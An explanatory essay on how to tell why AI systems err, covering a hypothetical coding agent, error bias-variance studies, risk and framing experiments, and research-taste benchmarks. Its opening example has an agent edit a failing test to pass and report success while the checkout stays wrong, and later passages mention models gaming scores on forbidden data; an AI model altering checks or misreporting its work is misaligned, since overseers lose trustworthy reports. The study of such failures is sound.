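The swap test is much easier to carry out on an AI system than on Anna and Bram, because researchers can run the system many times from the same starting point and change a single sentence of its instructions. But the possible explanations are the same. An AI system can lack information, reason badly or pursue something its developers didn't intend, and it may also be doing a different task from the one its user had in mind.

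### One failure, four explanations

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI program that can edit code and run commands, to repair an online shop's checkout. An automated test checks that an order worth 100 euros costs 121 euros with tax, but the checkout charges 119. The agent changes the test to accept 119 and reports that every test passes, although the checkout still charges too little.

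The agent may have lacked information. If the only tax rate in the project's notes was an old one of 19%, it had reason to think the test was wrong. Or the notes may have given both rates with their dates, and the agent mixed them up. Its training may instead have rewarded it for passing tests by any means, so that it now aims to pass tests rather than build a working checkout. Or its instructions may have asked for a version that passes every test within five minutes, for a demonstration with imaginary customers. Editing the test could then be a reasonable stopgap, as long as the agent says what it has done.

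| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Tell the agent that the tax rate is 21% | It repairs the checkout |
| Failed reasoning | Allow more computation, or repeat the run | It repairs the checkout when it has more computation, or in some of the repeated runs |
| Different objective | Keep the company's goal fixed, supply the facts and plenty of time, and lock the test file | It writes code that charges 121 euros for the test order and leaves the tax wrong on other orders |
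| Different task | Give it a day instead of five minutes, or say that real customers will use the checkout tonight | It repairs the checkout |

Each change can affect more than one thing. Telling the agent the tax rate also hints that someone cares about tax, so a researcher should also try a message that mentions tax without giving the rate. A longer deadline may lead the agent to think for longer as well as making the task less urgent. The researcher can separate these effects by changing the stated deadline while keeping the amount of computation the same. Statements about stakes work only if the agent believes them, and an agent that suspects a test may be solving a different problem from the one the researcher intended.

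Repeating the run is the easiest check, but it only distinguishes random slips from other causes. If the agent edits the test in all 30 runs, the cause could be the old tax rate, a recurring fault in its reasoning, a different objective or the short deadline.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to divide AI systems' errors into two parts:

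error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. For a single software test that an agent passes in a share m of its runs, the equation becomes

1 − m = (1 − m)² + m(1 − m)

Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time on a set of 100 tests. One always fails the same 20 tests, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails each test in 20% of runs, so its variance is 0.16 and its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8.

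The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions on topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to one's objectives. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the equation based on the probability of each answer.

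| Change | Effect on variance's share of the error |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Larger model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Stayed about the same or rose, with noisy results |
| Larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell, because the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers |

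Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the first result. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs, although they were about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since long arguments may lead to more of a question's wrong answers than short ones.

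They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, bias fell much faster than variance. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

### Does a repeated error mean a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues link bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents. They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, their failures are likely to be inconsistent and to serve no stable goal.

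But a false belief also produces bias. If the checkout agent reads the old tax rate in every run, it will edit the test every time, even though its goal is the same as the company's. Likewise, a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief or uses a faulty method, and nothing suggests that its goal is to answer incorrectly.

The imitation experiment shows that limited ability can produce bias too. The models all had the same training target, but the small ones lost the correct path and got stuck. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a system's inclinations. The small models' errors therefore give little evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

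Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts in their discussion. The first is the gap between a system's average behaviour and the objective it was trained on, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. An agent whose training rewarded it for passing tests by any means would show the second kind. The researchers believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, so their experiments don't show how common it is, but they worry that it could dominate as the other errors shrink.

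The critique also points out that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it almost never goes wrong. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would not stay the same from run to run. That follows if the variance comes from changing goals, but if it comes from unsteady reasoning, the system could have the same goal every time and fail to reach it in different ways.

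The two sides agree more about the measurements. The critique accepts that variance's share grows with task length, and Hägele and colleagues call this the most robust finding in their revised online summary. They describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. A member of the team also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

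### Variation with a cause

Some behavior that looks random may be a response to small differences in the task. If the checkout agent edits the test whenever it has five minutes and repairs the checkout whenever it has a day, an observer who doesn't know the deadlines will think the agent is erratic.

For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each version three times. Suppose a model always answers correctly after five of the sets and always incorrectly after the other five. The pooled results would show a lot of variance, but the model would never have changed its answer to the same prompt. Changing the answer to a science question because of unrelated examples is still an error. Comparing runs within each set would show that something in the examples misled the model, and a developer would need to find out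 what it was to correct the error.

This can't explain the results for software bugs, because the agents received the same instructions each time. But two runs can diverge after a chance difference at the start. If one agent opens the tax notes first and another opens the test, they have different information for their next choice, and both may respond sensibly. Such differences have more time to build up in long tasks. A researcher could check this by starting several new runs from the same half-finished state.

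### A consistent dislike of risk?

Many AI tasks have no single right answer, so researchers have also tested whether language models choose consistently. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models pairs of investments and had them reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. They described the value of an investment as

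V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is its average return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. These differences can change a decision. With an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% on offer, or 12% and 30%, the formula implies that Qwen3 8B should favour the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

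When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, the models always favoured it. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But when the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from their other tests by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results, a correction that someone who asks a model for advice only once doesn't get.

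Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two over the other. This shift is hard to explain as a sensible response. Unlike a diner who learns something about a kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu, the models could not learn anything about the original two investments from the third, because their returns and risks were already known.

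Buchanan and Foster conclude that language models have stable, measurable preferences about risk, within limits. In their view, the order in which a model ranks its options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, so presentation affects the choice only when the options are almost equally attractive. They also trained one model to have a β of 0.0001 and, separately, 0.0045, and their method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from new choices. This check, which nobody can run on people, shows that the method can find a preference that developers have trained into a model. The answers of a model without that training may still come from something other than a preference.

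### What happens when models reason first

If presentation affects a model's choices because the model hasn't worked through the options, more reasoning should reduce the effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. The order of the gambles, and whether the prompt described them as gains or losses, had a large effect on conversational models but little effect on reasoning models.

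Comparisons between pairs of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that models followed the basic rules of rational choice more often when they could write out their thinking before answering. Both results suggest that many of the inconsistencies are errors of analysis, but they don't show that the reasoning models have the right attitude to risk.

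All the models also chose differently when given a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, and the change was much larger for conversational models. Ge and colleagues describe a gamble with a 70% chance of 100 dollars, which might pay out 15 times in a sample of 20. If the alternative is a certain 72 dollars, a model that maximizes the average payoff should take the 72 dollars when given the true probability, but it can reasonably gamble when given only the sample. Some of the difference in choices may therefore come from different information rather than poor reasoning.

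### Who is waiting for the money?

Choices about delay are harder to interpret, because a language model doesn't spend the money or wait for it. Its answer might reflect what a typical person would choose, what its user should choose, or an assumption about what an AI system should choose. These are different decision problems, and a short question about whether to take $100 now or $120 next year doesn't specify which one the model should solve.

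*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices changed between prompts emphasising the future and prompts emphasising the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. The models adjusted only partly when the researchers changed the identity or location of the person the models were choosing for. Following an instruction about the future is a sensible response to the task, so the shift towards later rewards doesn't by itself show that the models lack stable preferences.

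Other results look more like errors. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller bonus for a longer wait. Doubts about whether the money will arrive can't explain this, because they would lead the model to require a bigger bonus. The larger Qwen3-8B required a bigger bonus for longer waits, so a discount curve fitted to one model's answers may be a poor guide to another model, or even to the same model with a different prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends checking that such a curve stays stable across contexts and comparing it with people's choices.

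### Stakes that change beliefs

Stating the stakes should be a good test of whether a system responds to its circumstances. If a prompt says that missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a model should lower its threshold for treatment from 50% to 10%, but its estimate of the patient's chance of being ill should stay the same.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that telling models how bad each kind of error would be also changed their probability estimates. The typical shift was between 0.11 and 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when researchers repeated the original question. The shifts were largest for Llama and DeepSeek models. Suppose a model first puts a patient's risk at 8%, then raises it to 20% and recommends treatment when told that a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The new threshold for treatment is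 10%, so the model recommends treatment only because it raised its estimate, which it had no evidence for doing. An observer who saw only the recommendation would think the model had responded correctly to the stakes.

Wording can have an even larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The question had two logically equivalent versions, one emphasizing individual risk and the other cooperation. Models chose option B in 4.3% of runs with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

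This is strong evidence against inferring a fixed preference from answers to a single prompt. It is weaker evidence of irrationality, because the best choice in such a vote can depend on how many others will choose the same option. A model that expects the cooperative wording to sway other voters may have good reason to vote the same way. Asking each model to predict the other votes would help distinguish this explanation from a direct effect of the wording.

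These results also measure a different kind of stability from the one Buchanan and Foster tested. They kept the wording of the question nearly fixed and varied the investments, so their models could rank investments consistently and still answer a reworded question differently.

### Judging choices with everything else fixed

A research agent can fail because it picks a poor experiment or because it writes faulty code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these causes by dividing the work between two roles. The Researcher designs experiments and interprets the results, while the Coder carries them out. The Researcher can be any of 20 models or a human expert, but the Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

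Every Researcher has the same goal, the highest score on a machine-learning problem, and the same limit of 40 hours on one specialised chip. For each of eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with the best attempt by at least two experts, out of 24 experts overall. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The goal, tools and experimental budget were the same, so they can't explain the gap.

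Splitting the work might have held some models back, since a Researcher can't see the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder, so the split had no detectable effect.

The 40-hour limit covered only experiments, not thinking. When a version of Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, though the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Information seemed to matter more. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four problems, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few problems, neither fall was statistically significant. A model that does worse without these details may still be making the best choices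 it can with the information it has.

Two models, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused to work on one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data, because a refusal doesn't show how well a model designs experiments. They also checked whether models had got their scores in forbidden ways, such as training on data meant only for checking progress. A model that does this may be very good at raising its score, but it is no longer solving the same problem as the others.

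*TasteVal* judges choices by their results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, instead asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. Some of the model's disagreements may be errors of judgment, but others could come from different views about which problems matter. *TasteVal* avoids that ambiguity by fixing the goal in advance, but it can't measure how well a model chooses problems to work on.

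The transcripts from *TasteVal* also suggest a weakness in how Fable 5.1 handles noisy scores. The strongest human Researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The human experts had the same budget, so limited computing time doesn't easily explain the difference. The model may have lacked information about how noisy the scores were, or it may have had that information and drawn the wrong conclusions from small improvements. Giving it the size of the noise at the start would help show which.
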